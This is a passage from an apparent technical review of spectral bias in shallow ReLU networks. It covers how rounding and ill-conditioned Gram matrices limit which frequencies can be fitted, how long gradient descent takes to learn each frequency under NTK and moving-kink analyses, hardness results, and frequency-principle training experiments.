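These numbers leave out constant factors. For one input, the condition number is about 3.9n⁴, which moves the crossing to about 18 neurons in single precision and 1,030 in double. Each mode also adds half an oscillation, so 18 modes reach only about nine full oscillations across the interval.

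He and colleagues use the fixed threshold. With 16 decimal digits of precision, they estimate the limit for a ReLU network to be on the order of 10,000 modes. Their formula gives about 460 for the squared ReLU and 100 for the cubed ReLU, whose eigenvalues fall faster.

The crossing also separates two kinds of error. Below it, the grid is too coarse to use all the frequencies that the arithmetic allows. The network's output is piecewise linear, so the error shrinks as n^(−2/d) times the size of the target's second derivatives. More neurons help here, but with ten inputs, halving the error takes 32 times as many. Zhang and colleagues note that a smoother activation may do better here on a smooth target because its grid error is smaller.

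Above the crossing, the lost modes cause most of the error. If the target has p square-integrable derivatives, the error is of order ε^(p/(2d+3)) times the size of those derivatives. For one input and p = 2, this factor is about 0.0017 in single precision and 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ in double. Adding neurons or data does not reduce it. A very smooth target has a large p and small derivatives, so the lost modes contain almost none of it.

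### A steep step in two bases

Zhang and colleagues first fitted a steep step, arctan(25x), with ReLU neurons and with hats, using 100 and then 1,000 basis functions, in single and in double precision. They spaced the kinks either evenly or adaptively. Adaptive kinks divide the total rise of the target into equal parts, which puts half of them between −0.04 and 0.04. The table gives the mean squared error (MSE) of each fit.

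| basis and kinks | single, n = 100 | single, n = 1,000 | double, n = 100 | double, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, even | 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| hat, even | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| ReLU, adaptive | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| hat, adaptive | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

With evenly spaced kinks in single precision, using ten times as many hat functions reduces the error by a factor of nearly 13,000, whereas using ten times as many neurons increases it slightly. The network's final error is a million times larger than that of the hat functions. In double precision, the errors for the two bases agree to all the digits reported.

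The hat error is the ordinary error of piecewise linear approximation. For grid spacing h, the textbook formula is h⁴/720 times the integral of f''², which gives a mean squared error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ with a thousand hats. The network's double-precision error also matches this value, so rounding has no visible effect there. The bound from the truncated fit explains why, since ‖f''‖ is about 111 for this target and, with η = ε, the rounding term adds at most 2 × 10⁻¹² to the mean squared error in double precision. In single precision, the bound on that term rises to about 10⁻³.

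In Zhang and colleagues' results, the network's single-precision error at n = 100 is 56 times that of the hats on the same grid, so precision is already the main limit with a hundred neurons. These results do not support their claims that the error comes from the coarse grid and that the two bases are about equal there.

The fixed threshold η = ε describes this experiment much better than η = nε, which is too cautious. The size of each frequency component of arctan(25x) is known, so one can calculate the error from dropping everything above a given frequency, although the paper does not do this. With η = ε in single precision, the cut-off is at an angular frequency of about 50, or 16 full oscillations across the interval. The predicted error is then 9.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the measured error with a hundred neurons is 9.6 × 10⁻⁵. The slight increase to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a cut-off of about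 47 instead of 50. With η = nε, the predicted errors would be about 0.01 for a hundred neurons and 0.04 for a thousand, far larger than those measured.

Adaptive kinks help somewhat. At the centre of the step they are about 16 times as dense as evenly spaced kinks. Local frequency is proportional to the fourth root of the density, so the retained modes oscillate roughly twice as fast there. Zhang and colleagues found that fewer leading modes were then enough to represent the target. With a thousand neurons in single precision, adaptive kinks reduce the error by a factor of 13, but it is still 100,000 times the error with hat functions, even though the kinks are where they are needed.

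In double precision, the adaptive network does worse than the adaptive hats, by 43% with a hundred functions and 15% with a thousand. The paper does not discuss this gap.

### Predicting nine fits

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues set the cut-off ratio η by hand. The targets were f(x) = cos(6πx) − sin(2πx), f(3x) and f(9x), the last two oscillating three and nine times as fast as the first. They fitted each target using 2,000 evenly spaced kinks and 2,000 samples, changing only η between fits, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹.

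The theory predicts each result. Zhang and colleagues do not give these predictions, but they follow from a short calculation. Since λₖ/λ₁ = (w₁/wₖ)⁴ with w₁ ≈ 0.938, a mode survives if its angular frequency is at most 0.938 η^(−1/4). Each of the two waves in a target has a mean square of one half, so the error should be near 1 if both are lost, near 0.5 if one is lost, and small if both are kept. The table compares these predictions with the measured mean squared errors and gives the two angular frequencies of each target in the heading.

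| cut-off ratio η | highest frequency kept | f(x): 6.3 and 18.8 | f(3x): 18.8 and 56.5 | f(9x): 56.5 and 169.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5.3 | both lost: 1.28 | both lost: 1.19 | both lost: 1.15 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 29.7 | both kept: 0.00094 | one lost: 0.539 | both lost: 1.04 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 167 | both kept: 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | both kept: 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | one lost: 0.465 |
| hats, any of the three | all on the grid | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

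All nine predictions are correct. The narrowest margin is for f(9x) at η = 10⁻⁹, where the faster wave is only 2% above the cut-off. Without the constant 0.938, the cut-off would be 178 and this prediction would be wrong, so the test supports the exact eigenvalues as well as the fourth power. The measured error is a little below 0.5 because the modes just under the cut-off can still reproduce a few per cent of a wave just above it.

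The errors above 1 need another explanation, because a network that outputs zero would have an error of only about 1. The likely cause is the constant c, which the paper sets to f(−1). This equals 1 for all three targets, and the retained modes have to cancel it but cannot do so fully, because every mode is zero at the left end. At η = 10⁻³, only three modes remain, and the uncancelled part of the constant adds about 0.13 to the error. At η = 10⁻⁶, it adds 0.02. The excess error for f(9x) is 0.15 and 0.04, respectively. The largest pointwise errors, up to 2.88, also fit this explanation, since the targets never exceed 2 in size and losing both waves could not alone cause an error that large.

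The fits that keep both waves are still much less accurate than those with hats. At η = 10⁻⁹, the network's error on f(x) is about 2,700 times as large. Most of this error comes from the ends of the interval. Once the constant is subtracted, the target has a slope of −2π at the left end, where each mode is flat. At the right end, the target curves strongly, while each mode has zero curvature. Making up these differences requires high frequencies, which truncation removes. A rough estimate of the resulting error is within about 40% of all three measured errors. So even for a wave well below the cut-off, the fit loses some accuracy if the wave does not match the modes at the ends.

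The hat functions give the same error at every η because their smallest eigenvalue is never far below their largest, so the cut-off removes nothing. Their mean squared error rises by a factor of 81 each time the target's frequency triples. This is the normal grid error, because the second derivative grows ninefold and the mean squared error is proportional to its square. The hat functions therefore also fit high frequencies less accurately, but adding grid points fixes this.

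### Solving without the Gram matrix

All these limits depend partly on the solver, because a solver can fit sampled values directly, using a table of every neuron's value at every sample point instead of forming the Gram matrix G. Up to scaling, the singular values of this table (the counterpart of eigenvalues for a rectangular matrix) are the square roots of the eigenvalues of G.

In *Solving High-Dimensional PDEs Using Linearized Neural Networks*, Mao, Xu and Xu (2026) held the neurons fixed and compared solving with the Gram matrix to fitting the samples directly. With tanh neurons and targets sin(mπx) for m = 1, 2 and 4, the Gram matrix gave errors of order 10⁻⁷, while the direct fit gave errors below 10⁻¹⁴. With two inputs, the corresponding figures were 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰. The tanh Gram matrix is so ill-conditioned that its condition number is 5.5 × 10¹³ with eight neurons and one input,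 but the direct fit still came close to machine precision.

This agrees with the general theory. *Frame approximation with bounded coefficients* (2020) gives a limiting accuracy of order √ε for the truncated Gram matrix. A tall least-squares system, with many more test functions than unknowns, can reach order ε. In double precision, these accuracies are about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶.

For the ReLU network, a cut-off of η on the singular values of the sample table corresponds to a cut-off of η² on the eigenvalues of G. This raises the highest frequency kept to about 0.938 η^(−1/2), which in single precision is 2,700 instead of 50. A thousand evenly spaced kinks cannot represent frequencies beyond about 1,570 at any precision. By this estimate, a direct fit in single precision could have been nearly as accurate as the hat functions on arctan(25x), but Zhang and colleagues do not report such a fit. Their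 nine results confirm that their cut-off acted on the Gram matrix, because otherwise the network would have fitted f(x) at η = 10⁻³.

A better solver does not always help as much. When Mao and colleagues changed only the solver for squared-ReLU neurons with one input, keeping the same sample points, the fits became slightly more stable. The singular values still fall with frequency, though half as fast on a logarithmic scale. Changing the solver only moves the cut-off, which switching to hats removes.

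### Double precision, dimension and moving neurons

For functions like these, with one input and a direct solver, double precision removes the problem, so one could object that the tests make an easy problem look hard. In double precision the network matches the hats on arctan(25x), and it fails on f(3x) and f(9x) because the chosen cut-off is far above machine precision. With 2,000 neurons and the cautious rule η = nε, double precision keeps frequencies up to about 1,150, nearly seven times the fastest wave in the test.

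But the tests with a manual cut-off are relevant outside double-precision least squares. Machine-learning software usually computes in single precision or lower, and 10⁻³ is about the machine precision of 16-bit half-precision numbers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the ε in the formulas can also stand for the relative error in the data, and 16-digit arithmetic does not help when measurements are accurate only to one part in a thousand.

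Extra digits also help less with each additional input. Under the fixed threshold, going from single to double precision raises the highest frequency by a factor of about 150 with one input, 56 with two and less than 5 with ten. For smooth neurons the gain can be smaller still. In *Fully Deterministic Shallow Neural Networks with Localized Activations*, Bi and Deng (2026) prove that for fixed bump-shaped neurons on the unit ball in three or more dimensions, the condition number grows at least exponentially with the resolution. Doubling the number of digits therefore at most about doubles the highest resolution at which the whole matrix stays numerically invertible.

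There is little direct evidence about high frequencies in high dimensions. Zhang and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for 25,600 evenly spaced neurons with two inputs and found the predicted decline, but they reported no fits. Mao and colleagues fitted a target with up to six inputs, and the error fell at the predicted rate. However, their target was a product of the waves sin(πxᵢ/2), each of which completes only half an oscillation, so the test did not cover high frequencies. *Spectral Convergence of Random Feature Method in Multiple Dimensions* (2026) notes that in numerical experiments, the singular values may fall more slowly as the dimension increases. This is compatible with a lower frequency limit because it describes the decline by rank, not by frequency.

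The neurons stay fixed in all of these tests. The adaptive kinks come closest to trained neurons, because the experimenters used full knowledge of the target to place them roughly where good training might. In single precision, they gave a better fit than evenly spaced kinks, but rounding still limited its accuracy. So for targets with one steep step, learning good positions could reduce the difficulty without removing it.

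## Theory: how long each frequency takes to learn

Rounding error determines which frequencies a direct solver can recover. A network trained by gradient descent can also miss a high frequency because training stopped too soon, and most runs end long before rounding matters. As long as the neurons stay fixed, the time it takes to learn each frequency depends on the same eigenvalues.

### Fixed neurons, one mode at a time

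Zhang and colleagues solve the gradient flow equation for fixed neurons, da/dt = f − Ga, by splitting a and f along the eigenvectors of G. Writing âₖ and f̂ₖ for the components along the k-th eigenvector, they get

âₖ(t) = f̂ₖ/λₖ + (âₖ(0) − f̂ₖ/λₖ)e^(−λₖt).

The first term is the least-squares solution and the second is the remaining error. The components don't affect each other, and the error in the fitted curve shrinks by the same factors e^(−λₖt).

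The first and tenth modes on the interval have angular frequencies of 0.938 and 14.9. By the fourth-power law, mode 10 takes (14.9/0.938)⁴, or about 64,000, times as long to learn as mode 1, although it completes fewer than five oscillations on the interval. Mode 100 takes about 770 million times as long as mode 1.

Widening the network doesn't reduce the number of steps needed to learn each frequency. Doubling the width doubles every eigenvalue, but gradient descent becomes unstable if its step size exceeds 2/λ₁, so the largest stable step size halves. With a step size of 1/λ₁, the error in mode k shrinks to 37% of its size in about λ₁/λₖ steps, whatever the width.

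This makes a limited number of steps behave much like a cut-off in least squares. After N steps, training has mostly learned the modes with λₖ/λ₁ well above 1/N and has barely changed those well below it. A million steps therefore keep roughly the same frequencies as a cut-off ratio of 10⁻⁶, which in the least-squares tests lost the faster wave of cos(18πx) − sin(6πx). The difference is that more training can recover this wave, after about 13 million steps. (Stopping early can also be useful, when the high frequencies contain mostly noise.)

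### The neural tangent kernel

To include the hidden layer, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Let h(x) be the network's output and θ the list of all its trainable parameters. The kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = ∇h(x) · ∇h(x′),

where ∇h(x) lists the derivatives of the output at x with respect to each parameter. Like Macià and Nakamura's kernel, which is the special case with fixed kinks, it gives the change in the output at x when gradient descent reacts to an error at x′.

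In general, the kernel changes as the weights move. Jacot and colleagues showed that this change vanishes in the limit of infinite width when the output is divided by the square root of the width. Each parameter then moves very little, but together these small movements change the output a lot. Because the kernel stays at its starting value, the error obeys a linear equation, and its component along each eigenfunction of the kernel again decays exponentially at a rate given by the corresponding eigenvalue.

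Proofs for finite networks assume enormous widths. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) builds on a theorem that requires the width to grow at least as the seventh power of the number of training points. For a thousand points, that factor alone is 10²¹. Such a width is sufficient but may be far greater than necessary, since the learning times measured in the paper with 4,000 neurons closely follow the predicted rates.

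### Even and odd frequencies on a circle

The kernel is easiest to analyze when the inputs are evenly spaced on a circle, where waves have no boundary effects. Basri and colleagues' basic network has ReLU neurons without biases. They train only the hidden weights and fix each output weight at 1 or −1.

The derivative of a neuron with respect to its hidden weights is plus or minus the input x where the neuron is active, and zero elsewhere. Two inputs therefore contribute their dot product, cos θ, for every neuron that is active at both, where θ is the angle between them. Each neuron is active on half the circle, and a randomly oriented half contains both points with probability (π − θ)/2π. Averaged over the neurons, the kernel is

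K(θ) = cos θ · (π − θ)/2π.

The kernel depends only on the angle between the two points. Applying it to a wave returns a multiple of the same wave, so the Fourier modes are its eigenfunctions. For even frequencies k ≥ 2, Basri and colleagues find eigenvalues proportional to (k² + 1)/(k² − 1)², which is close to 1/k² for large k. Doubling a high frequency therefore makes it take about four times as long to learn, compared with sixteen times for fixed neurons on an interval.

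For odd k of 3 or more, the eigenvalue is zero. This follows from writing the ReLU as max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2. On the circle, z = w·x is a wave of frequency 1, and |z| contains only even frequencies because it has the same value at opposite points. No sum of such neurons can therefore contain cos(3θ), however wide the network is or however long it trains.

Basri and colleagues illustrated this by fitting 51 samples of cos(3θ) with 2,000 bias-free neurons, this time training only the output weights. The fit passed through every sample but was poor between them, because the network had to approximate frequency 3 with even frequencies. The network cannot represent frequency 3 but can learn frequency 4, which breaks the rule that lower frequencies are learned first.

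Adding trainable biases that start at zero lets the network learn the odd frequencies above 1. After rescaling, the kernel becomes (cos θ + 1)(π − θ)/4π. The cosine part still supplies only even frequencies beyond the first, but the new part, (π − θ)/4π, supplies the odd frequencies, with eigenvalues proportional to 1/k². The hidden weights in this network therefore learn the even frequencies above 1, and the biases learn the odd ones at similar rates.

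*Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, a Delft master's thesis (Kalvankar, 2026), examines how far real networks on the circle depart from this ideal. For a fixed set of low frequencies, replacing the full circle with N random samples changes the kernel by order N^(−1/2). Replacing infinite width with n neurons changes it by order n^(−1/2), as long as the kernel stays at its starting value.

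These are absolute errors, while the eigenvalues shrink as 1/k². The guarantees therefore give little information about frequencies above about N^(1/4) or n^(1/4), ignoring constants, which is only 10 for ten thousand samples or neurons.

The fixed-kernel description fails when Kalvankar lets the kernel change during training. In these experiments, narrow networks reach a lower loss than the frozen kernel does by strengthening their lowest-frequency components, which makes the low-frequency bias stronger. The kernel's alignment with the Fourier modes does not improve.

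### Why moving the kinks speeds up high frequencies

On the circle, training the hidden layer gives a decay of 1/k² instead of 1/k⁴. The gradient equations on the interval explain the difference. Let e = h − f be the error, and let

v(b) = ∫ e(x)σ(x − b) dx

be its overlap with a ReLU whose kink is at b. Gradient flow changes the output weights and kinks by

daᵢ/dt = −v(bᵢ) and dbᵢ/dt = −aᵢv′(bᵢ).

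The second derivative of a ReLU is a spike, so v″ = e. The output weights respond to the error integrated twice, and the kinks respond to the error integrated once. If the error is a wave of amplitude 1 and angular frequency ω, the responses are about 1/ω² for the output weights and |aᵢ|/ω for the kinks.

The same factors appear again when the parameters change the curve. Changing output weights adds ReLUs, which smooths the correction by another 1/ω². Shifting a kink by a small distance adds a step, which smooths it by only 1/ω. If the kinks are evenly spaced and all output weights have size α, a high-frequency error therefore decays at a rate of about

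(n/2) · (1/ω⁴ + α²/ω²).

The table uses this estimate to give the approximate number of steps needed to reduce the error to 37% of its initial value for each wave from the least-squares tests. The step size is the inverse of the largest decay rate. In the last column, the output weights start alternately at ½ and −½, as in some of Zhang and colleagues' training runs, and the network is wide enough that the weights stay near those values.

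| oscillations on [−1, 1] | angular frequency | output weights only | output weights and kinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 | 2,000 | 240 |
| 6 | 18.8 | 160,000 | 2,400 |
| 18 | 56.5 | 13 million | 22,000 |
| 54 | 169.6 | 1.1 billion | 200,000 |

Moving the kinks helps a great deal, even though each moves only slightly, but the benefit depends on the initial size of the output weights. If these weights start at a size of 0.03, moving the kinks contributes more than training the output weights only above an angular frequency of about 33, or ten oscillations. Below that, learning times still grow as the fourth power of the frequency.

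### The linear F-principle model

The same two terms appear in the linear F-principle model, which Yaoyu Zhang, Tao Luo, Zheng Ma and Zhi-Qin John Xu describe in *A Linear Frequency Principle Model to Understand the Absence of Overfitting in Neural Networks* (2021). It describes very wide two-layer ReLU networks near their starting weights, with any number of inputs d. The Fourier component of the output at frequency ξ moves towards the data at a rate of

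A/|ξ|^(d+3) + B/|ξ|^(d+1),

where A and B depend on the sizes of the initial weights. With one input, this is the sum of a fourth-power and a second-power term. With ten inputs, doubling the frequency divides the terms by 8,192 and 2,048. Training the hidden layer still slows the decay by two powers, but that matters less when there are eleven others.

The model also predicts the network's output between training points. If the network starts at zero and trains until it fits every point, it learns the curve through the data with the smallest total |ĥ(ξ)|², where ĥ is the curve's Fourier transform and each frequency is weighted by the inverse of its learning rate. With one input and only the A term, this minimises the integral of h″², which gives a cubic spline, a smooth piecewise cubic curve. With only the B term, it minimises the integral of h′², which gives straight lines between neighbouring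 points.

The frequency bias affects the final fit as well as the order in which the network learns frequencies. This helps when the target is a gentle curve, because straight lines or a spline are sensible guesses between samples, but they will miss a wave that oscillates several times between neighbouring samples.

### Uneven data

The calculations above assume data spread evenly over the domain. If one region has more data, its errors contribute more to the gradient, and training corrects them sooner. The follow-up paper *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri et al., 2020) finds that on the circle, a wave of frequency k takes time of order k²/p(x) to learn near a point x, where p(x) is the local density of the data. For inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions, the time is of order kᵈ/p(x).

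On the circle, learning a wave of twice the frequency in the same time therefore takes four times as much data. A fast wave where the data are dense can be learned before a slow one where they are sparse. Each eigenfunction also oscillates faster where the data are denser. If only the output weights are trained, the same reasoning gives a learning time that scales as k⁴/p(x), so doubling the frequency would require sixteen times as much data.

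### Lower bounds when the kinks move freely

The kernel results require each neuron to stay close to where it started. Zhang and colleagues also study training in which neurons can move much further. Their network has one input and finite width, and they train the output weights and kinks but not the slopes inside the ReLUs. The kinks start evenly spaced. A modified activation fades out any neuron whose kink drifts past the left end of the interval. They also assume that the output weights stay below a fixed size throughout training, which one cannot check in advance.

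The analysis tracks the component of a function v, whose second derivative is the error, along the m-th mode of the Gram kernel. Integrating by parts shows that this component equals the error's component along the m-th curve the network produces, divided by the square of that mode's frequency, so halving v's component also halves the error's.

The proof bounds how quickly this component of v can change. For a mode of order m, the output weights contribute at most about n/m⁴ to the rate of change. The kinks contribute at most about n/m³, because their term involves the mode's slope, which is of order m. If the error in mode m starts at a fixed size, the component starts at about 1/m². Halving it then takes time of at least order m/n, or at least order m steps when the step size is of order 1/n.

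The bound rises to order m² steps if the squared output weights also vary little from one neuron to the next and the width is at least of order m⁴. With fixed kinks, the corresponding bound is of order m⁴ steps, for widths of at least order m³.

All three results for gradient flow are lower bounds. For m = 10, leaving out constants, the two bounds for moving kinks are 10 and 100 steps, which almost any training run exceeds. These two bounds rule out very fast learning but do not show that learning is slow. The gap between m² and m⁴ also does not prove that moving the kinks speeds up training, although the estimate from the gradient equations above suggests that it does. That estimate grows as m², like the stronger bound for moving kinks. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the learning time grew as m to a power between 1.59 and 1.90.

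The width condition is also demanding, since a network with a thousand neurons meets it only up to about m = 5. For widths between m² and m⁴, the argument gives a bound of order √n steps, which is about 32 for that network.

There is also no matching upper bound, because a network with moving kinks may never reach the target. The loss cannot rise under gradient flow, but training can stall when v is zero at every kink and has zero slope at each kink whose output weight is non-zero. Every gradient is then zero, even though the error may still be large between the kinks. Zhang and colleagues note that this cannot happen in the limit of infinitely many neurons if the kinks continue to cover the whole interval.

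### How rare are good parameters?

The Rashomon bound does not depend on training speed. The proof uses a network with one input that averages its n neurons, with random output weights between −A and A, centred on zero. Let g be a function with g″ = f, where g and its slope are both zero at each end of the interval.

After two integrations by parts, the overlap between the network and the target becomes the average of aᵢg(bᵢ) over the neurons. These are independent random numbers with mean zero and size at most Aκ, where κ is the largest value of |g|. To fit f with a relative error of at most δ, their average must reach (1 − δ)‖f‖², where ‖f‖² is the integral of f². Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent numbers is likely to stray, limits the probability to

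exp(−n(1 − δ)²‖f‖⁴ / (2A²κ²)).

For a wave of frequency ν, κ is about ν⁻², which is why the exponent grows as ν⁴.

However, this growth assumes that A stays the same as the frequency increases. The wave cos(kπx) has a total change of slope of 4πk², and since the network averages its neurons, an exact fit needs output weights with an average size of at least 4πk². If we set A to this value, k cancels from the bound, which is then about 0.15 at every frequency for 100 neurons and a tolerance of 50%. So in this example, the strong dependence on frequency comes from keeping the weights in a fixed range. Faster waves need larger output weights, and the range eventually becomes too small to contain any good fit.

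### Searching for a periodic neuron

With many inputs, there is a stronger argument that gradient methods struggle to find fast waves. Suppose the target is cos(γw·x), where w is an unknown direction of length one and the inputs x are independent standard normal numbers. The average product of two such waves, with directions w and u, is

½e^(−γ²|w−u|²/2) + ½e^(−γ²|w+u|²/2).

For perpendicular directions and γ = 5, the average product of two waves is e⁻²⁵, or about 10⁻¹¹, while the average square of each wave is about ½. In a hundred dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so an enormous number of possible targets barely overlap with each other.

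The gradient depends on the target only through its overlap with the derivatives of the network's output. Each derivative can overlap noticeably with only a few of the possible targets, so for nearly every choice of w the gradient is the same to many decimal places and gives almost no information about which direction to search.

Shamir makes this precise for periodic targets and smooth input distributions in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (2018). When the target's frequency is high enough, the part of the gradient that depends on the target's weight vector w shrinks exponentially with the input dimension. A method that computes gradients with limited accuracy then needs exponentially many steps to learn the target.

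*On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) extends the difficulty to every efficient algorithm. When the inputs are normally distributed, there is a small amount of noise, and the frequency grows at least as fast as the square root of the dimension, any polynomial-time method for learning the neuron would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. This result depends on the noise, because the paper also gives an efficient lattice-based algorithm that recovers the neuron when the noise is exponentially small.

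Unlike the eigenvalue theory, Shamir's argument assumes nothing about the network, so it also applies to deep networks and to networks with other activations. But it requires many input variables, so it cannot explain why a network on an interval fails to learn a wave with 54 oscillations.

### When low frequencies do not come first

In *Is the Frequency Principle Always Valid?*, Zhai (2025) studies bias-free ReLU networks on a sphere, with fixed or trainable directions, and describes the F-principle as a tendency that some initial conditions or error distributions can reverse. This conclusion depends partly on what "learning first" means. Zhai compares how fast two components of the error are falling at a given moment, whereas a learning time measures how long each takes to shrink by a given fraction.

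Even in the linear theory, the error that halves soonest may not be the one that falls fastest or first reaches a given tolerance. The error in mode k falls at a rate of λₖ times its current size. On the circle with biases, the eigenvalue at frequency 4 is 4.6 times that at frequency 8. If the error at frequency 8 is ten times as large, it will fall faster at first, even though it takes 4.6 times as long to halve. A high-frequency error that starts just above a chosen tolerance can also drop below it before a large low-frequency error does.

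Zhai also derives a formula in which the frequency components of a single ReLU on the sphere decay exponentially. The formula cannot be right, because it gives a non-zero component at degree three, where direct integration gives exactly zero. The possibility of reversals does not depend on this formula.

A more basic limitation is that waves are often not eigenfunctions, so at each step of gradient descent, the error at one frequency depends partly on the errors at others. In *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, Wang and Gu (2026) study this for any finite set of fixed basis functions with trainable coefficients. They separate two reasons why a network may respond weakly to a given wave, low capacity and low speed. Capacity, between 0 and 1, is the share of the wave that the basis can represent. Speed is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how much each eigenfunction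 contributes to that share. The direct damping of an error at that frequency is capacity times speed.

On the same grid, ReLU neurons and hat functions have the same capacity at every frequency and differ only in how fast gradient descent learns each one. With hat functions, it learns all the frequencies the grid can represent at similar rates.

Wang and Gu prove that a network learns one frequency before another if an upper bound on the first's learning time is below a lower bound on the second's. In common cases, the network learns the lower frequency first, but this requires conditions on the basis, and for some pairs of frequencies the bounds don't establish an order. Their other main result applies when the coefficients start at zero and the components of the basis functions decay quickly enough relative to the target's. Under these conditions, the network's amplitude at high frequencies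 is negligible compared with the target's throughout training.

They also point out that several earlier proofs of the F-principle concern the size of gradients or of changes in the output, not the time a frequency needs to reach a chosen accuracy. For example, the theory by Xu and colleagues for tanh networks assumes small input weights and compares how fast two frequencies reduce the loss at a given moment.

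Transforming the inputs can also change the order of learning. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, argue that spectral bias is a special case of a preference for the principal modes of the data, the patterns that account for most of the variation among the inputs. Their result applies to a very different kind of network, whose width and then depth are taken to infinity, with activations such as sine or tanh and initial weights tuned so that signals neither die out nor become unstable. In this limit, the NTK is proportional to the correlations between the network's outputs for different inputs. If the inputs are small enough for the network to act almost linearly, these output correlations are nearly the same as the correlations between the inputs.

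As an example, Combette and colleagues replace each number x with many random sine waves evaluated at x, whose frequencies have mean μ and spread s. The eigenvalue for a wave of angular frequency ω is then proportional to

e^(−(ω−μ)²/2s²) + e^(−(ω+μ)²/2s²).

When μ is zero, training learns low frequencies first, as usual. With μ = 20 and s = 5, it learns frequency 20 about 1,500 times as fast as it learns a constant. It still learns the components with the largest eigenvalues first, but these no longer have the lowest frequencies.

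## Training experiments and the F-principle

The theory of training gives the time needed to learn each frequency when the neurons stay fixed or barely move. In experiments, all the weights can move freely while we record when each frequency appears in the output. The first experiments, from 2018, mostly used deep networks and looked only at the order in which frequencies appear. Later ones measured how long each frequency takes, so we can compare their results with the theory.

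### Sums of waves

The simplest test is to train a network on a sum of a few waves and take the Fourier transform of its output at regular intervals. Xu and colleagues used sin(x) + 2 sin(3x) + 3 sin(5x) on the interval from −10 to 10, rounded to the nearest multiple of 2 so that the graph is a staircase. They fitted 600 evenly spaced samples with a tanh network that had four hidden layers of 100 to 200 neurons. For training they used Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. At each frequency k they tracked the relative error

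|ĥ(k) − f̂(k)| / |f̂(k)|,

where ĥ and f̂ are the Fourier transforms of the output and the target. The errors at the four main peaks of the target's spectrum fell in order, from the lowest frequency to the highest, even though the fastest of the three waves was three times as high as the slowest.

Rahaman and colleagues tested the role of amplitude more directly. They trained a network with six layers of 256 ReLU neurons to fit a sum of ten sine waves with random phases. The waves had from 5 to 50 oscillations between 0 and 1, in steps of 5. Training used 200 evenly spaced points and 80,000 steps of Adam, and the results were averaged over ten runs. In one version all the waves had the same amplitude, and the network learned them from slow to fast. In the other, the amplitude rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so the fastest contributed 100 times as much to the squared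 error as the slowest. The network still learned the waves from slow to fast, although a method that always reduced the largest error first would have started with the fastest.

The linear theory also predicts this order. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/k², as they do on the circle, the error in the highest-frequency wave starts ten times as large as the error in the lowest-frequency wave but still falls only a tenth as fast. The high-frequency errors would fall faster at first only if the amplitudes rose more steeply than k².

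The two groups measured slightly different things. Rahaman's group compared only the size of each component with its target size, so a wave of the right height in the wrong place would count as learned. They also computed the spectrum on the 200 training points, which sample the fastest wave only four times per oscillation. Their result therefore shows how the network fits its training data, but gives little information about the curve between those points.

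Rahaman and colleagues attribute the order in which frequencies are learned to the growth of the weights. A high-frequency wave has steep slopes, steep slopes need large weights, and gradient descent enlarges the weights only gradually. In support, they recorded each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input, and found that it rose as the higher frequencies appeared. For a two-layer network with fixed neurons, this explanation and the one based on the Gram matrix are equivalent, because the modes with tiny eigenvalues are the ones that need large weights.

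The low-to-high frequency order is clear only if the initial weights are small. Xu and colleagues compared initial weights with standard deviations of 0.1 and 10 on a simple staircase function. With the small weights, the initial output was flat, and the trained network fitted both the 600 training points and the test points between them. With the large weights, the initial output fluctuated wildly and the F-principle was hard to see. That network also fitted the training points, but the initial fluctuations remained between them because no training data constrained the output there.

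### Random changes to trained weights

Rahaman and colleagues also tested how changing a trained network's parameters affects each frequency it has learned. They trained the same kind of network on waves with 10 to 50 oscillations, moved its parameters a chosen distance in a random direction, and computed how much of each wave remained. Averaged over 100 directions, the high frequencies disappeared at much smaller distances than the low ones. They concluded that many parameters must be set precisely together to produce high frequencies, and that the settings that do so fill only a small volume of parameter space.

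A short calculation gives the same result for a two-layer network with one input. Suppose each kink shifts by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation s. On average, the shifts blur the network's curve, multiplying a wave of angular frequency ω by e^(−ω²s²/2). With s = 0.005, a wave with 10 oscillations between 0 and 1 keeps 95% of its height, while one with 50 keeps 29%.

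Random errors in the output weights instead add a random mixture of neurons to the curve. This mixture consists mostly of low-frequency modes, because those have the largest eigenvalues. Low frequencies might therefore look more fragile if someone measured the total error instead of the fraction of each wave that remains. The experiment does show that high frequencies depend on precise parameters, but the least-squares fits had a different problem, which was that solving for the weights magnified the rounding errors.

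### Measuring frequency for images

*Frequency Principle* distinguishes two meanings of "frequency" for an image classifier, whose input is hundreds or thousands of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The F-principle is about response frequency, which is how quickly the classifier's output changes as the pixel values change. Image frequency is how quickly the brightness changes from one pixel to the next, so a sharp edge has high image frequencies. A blurred photograph has low image frequencies, but a classifier would still have high response frequencies if a tiny change to one of the photograph's pixels changed its answer.

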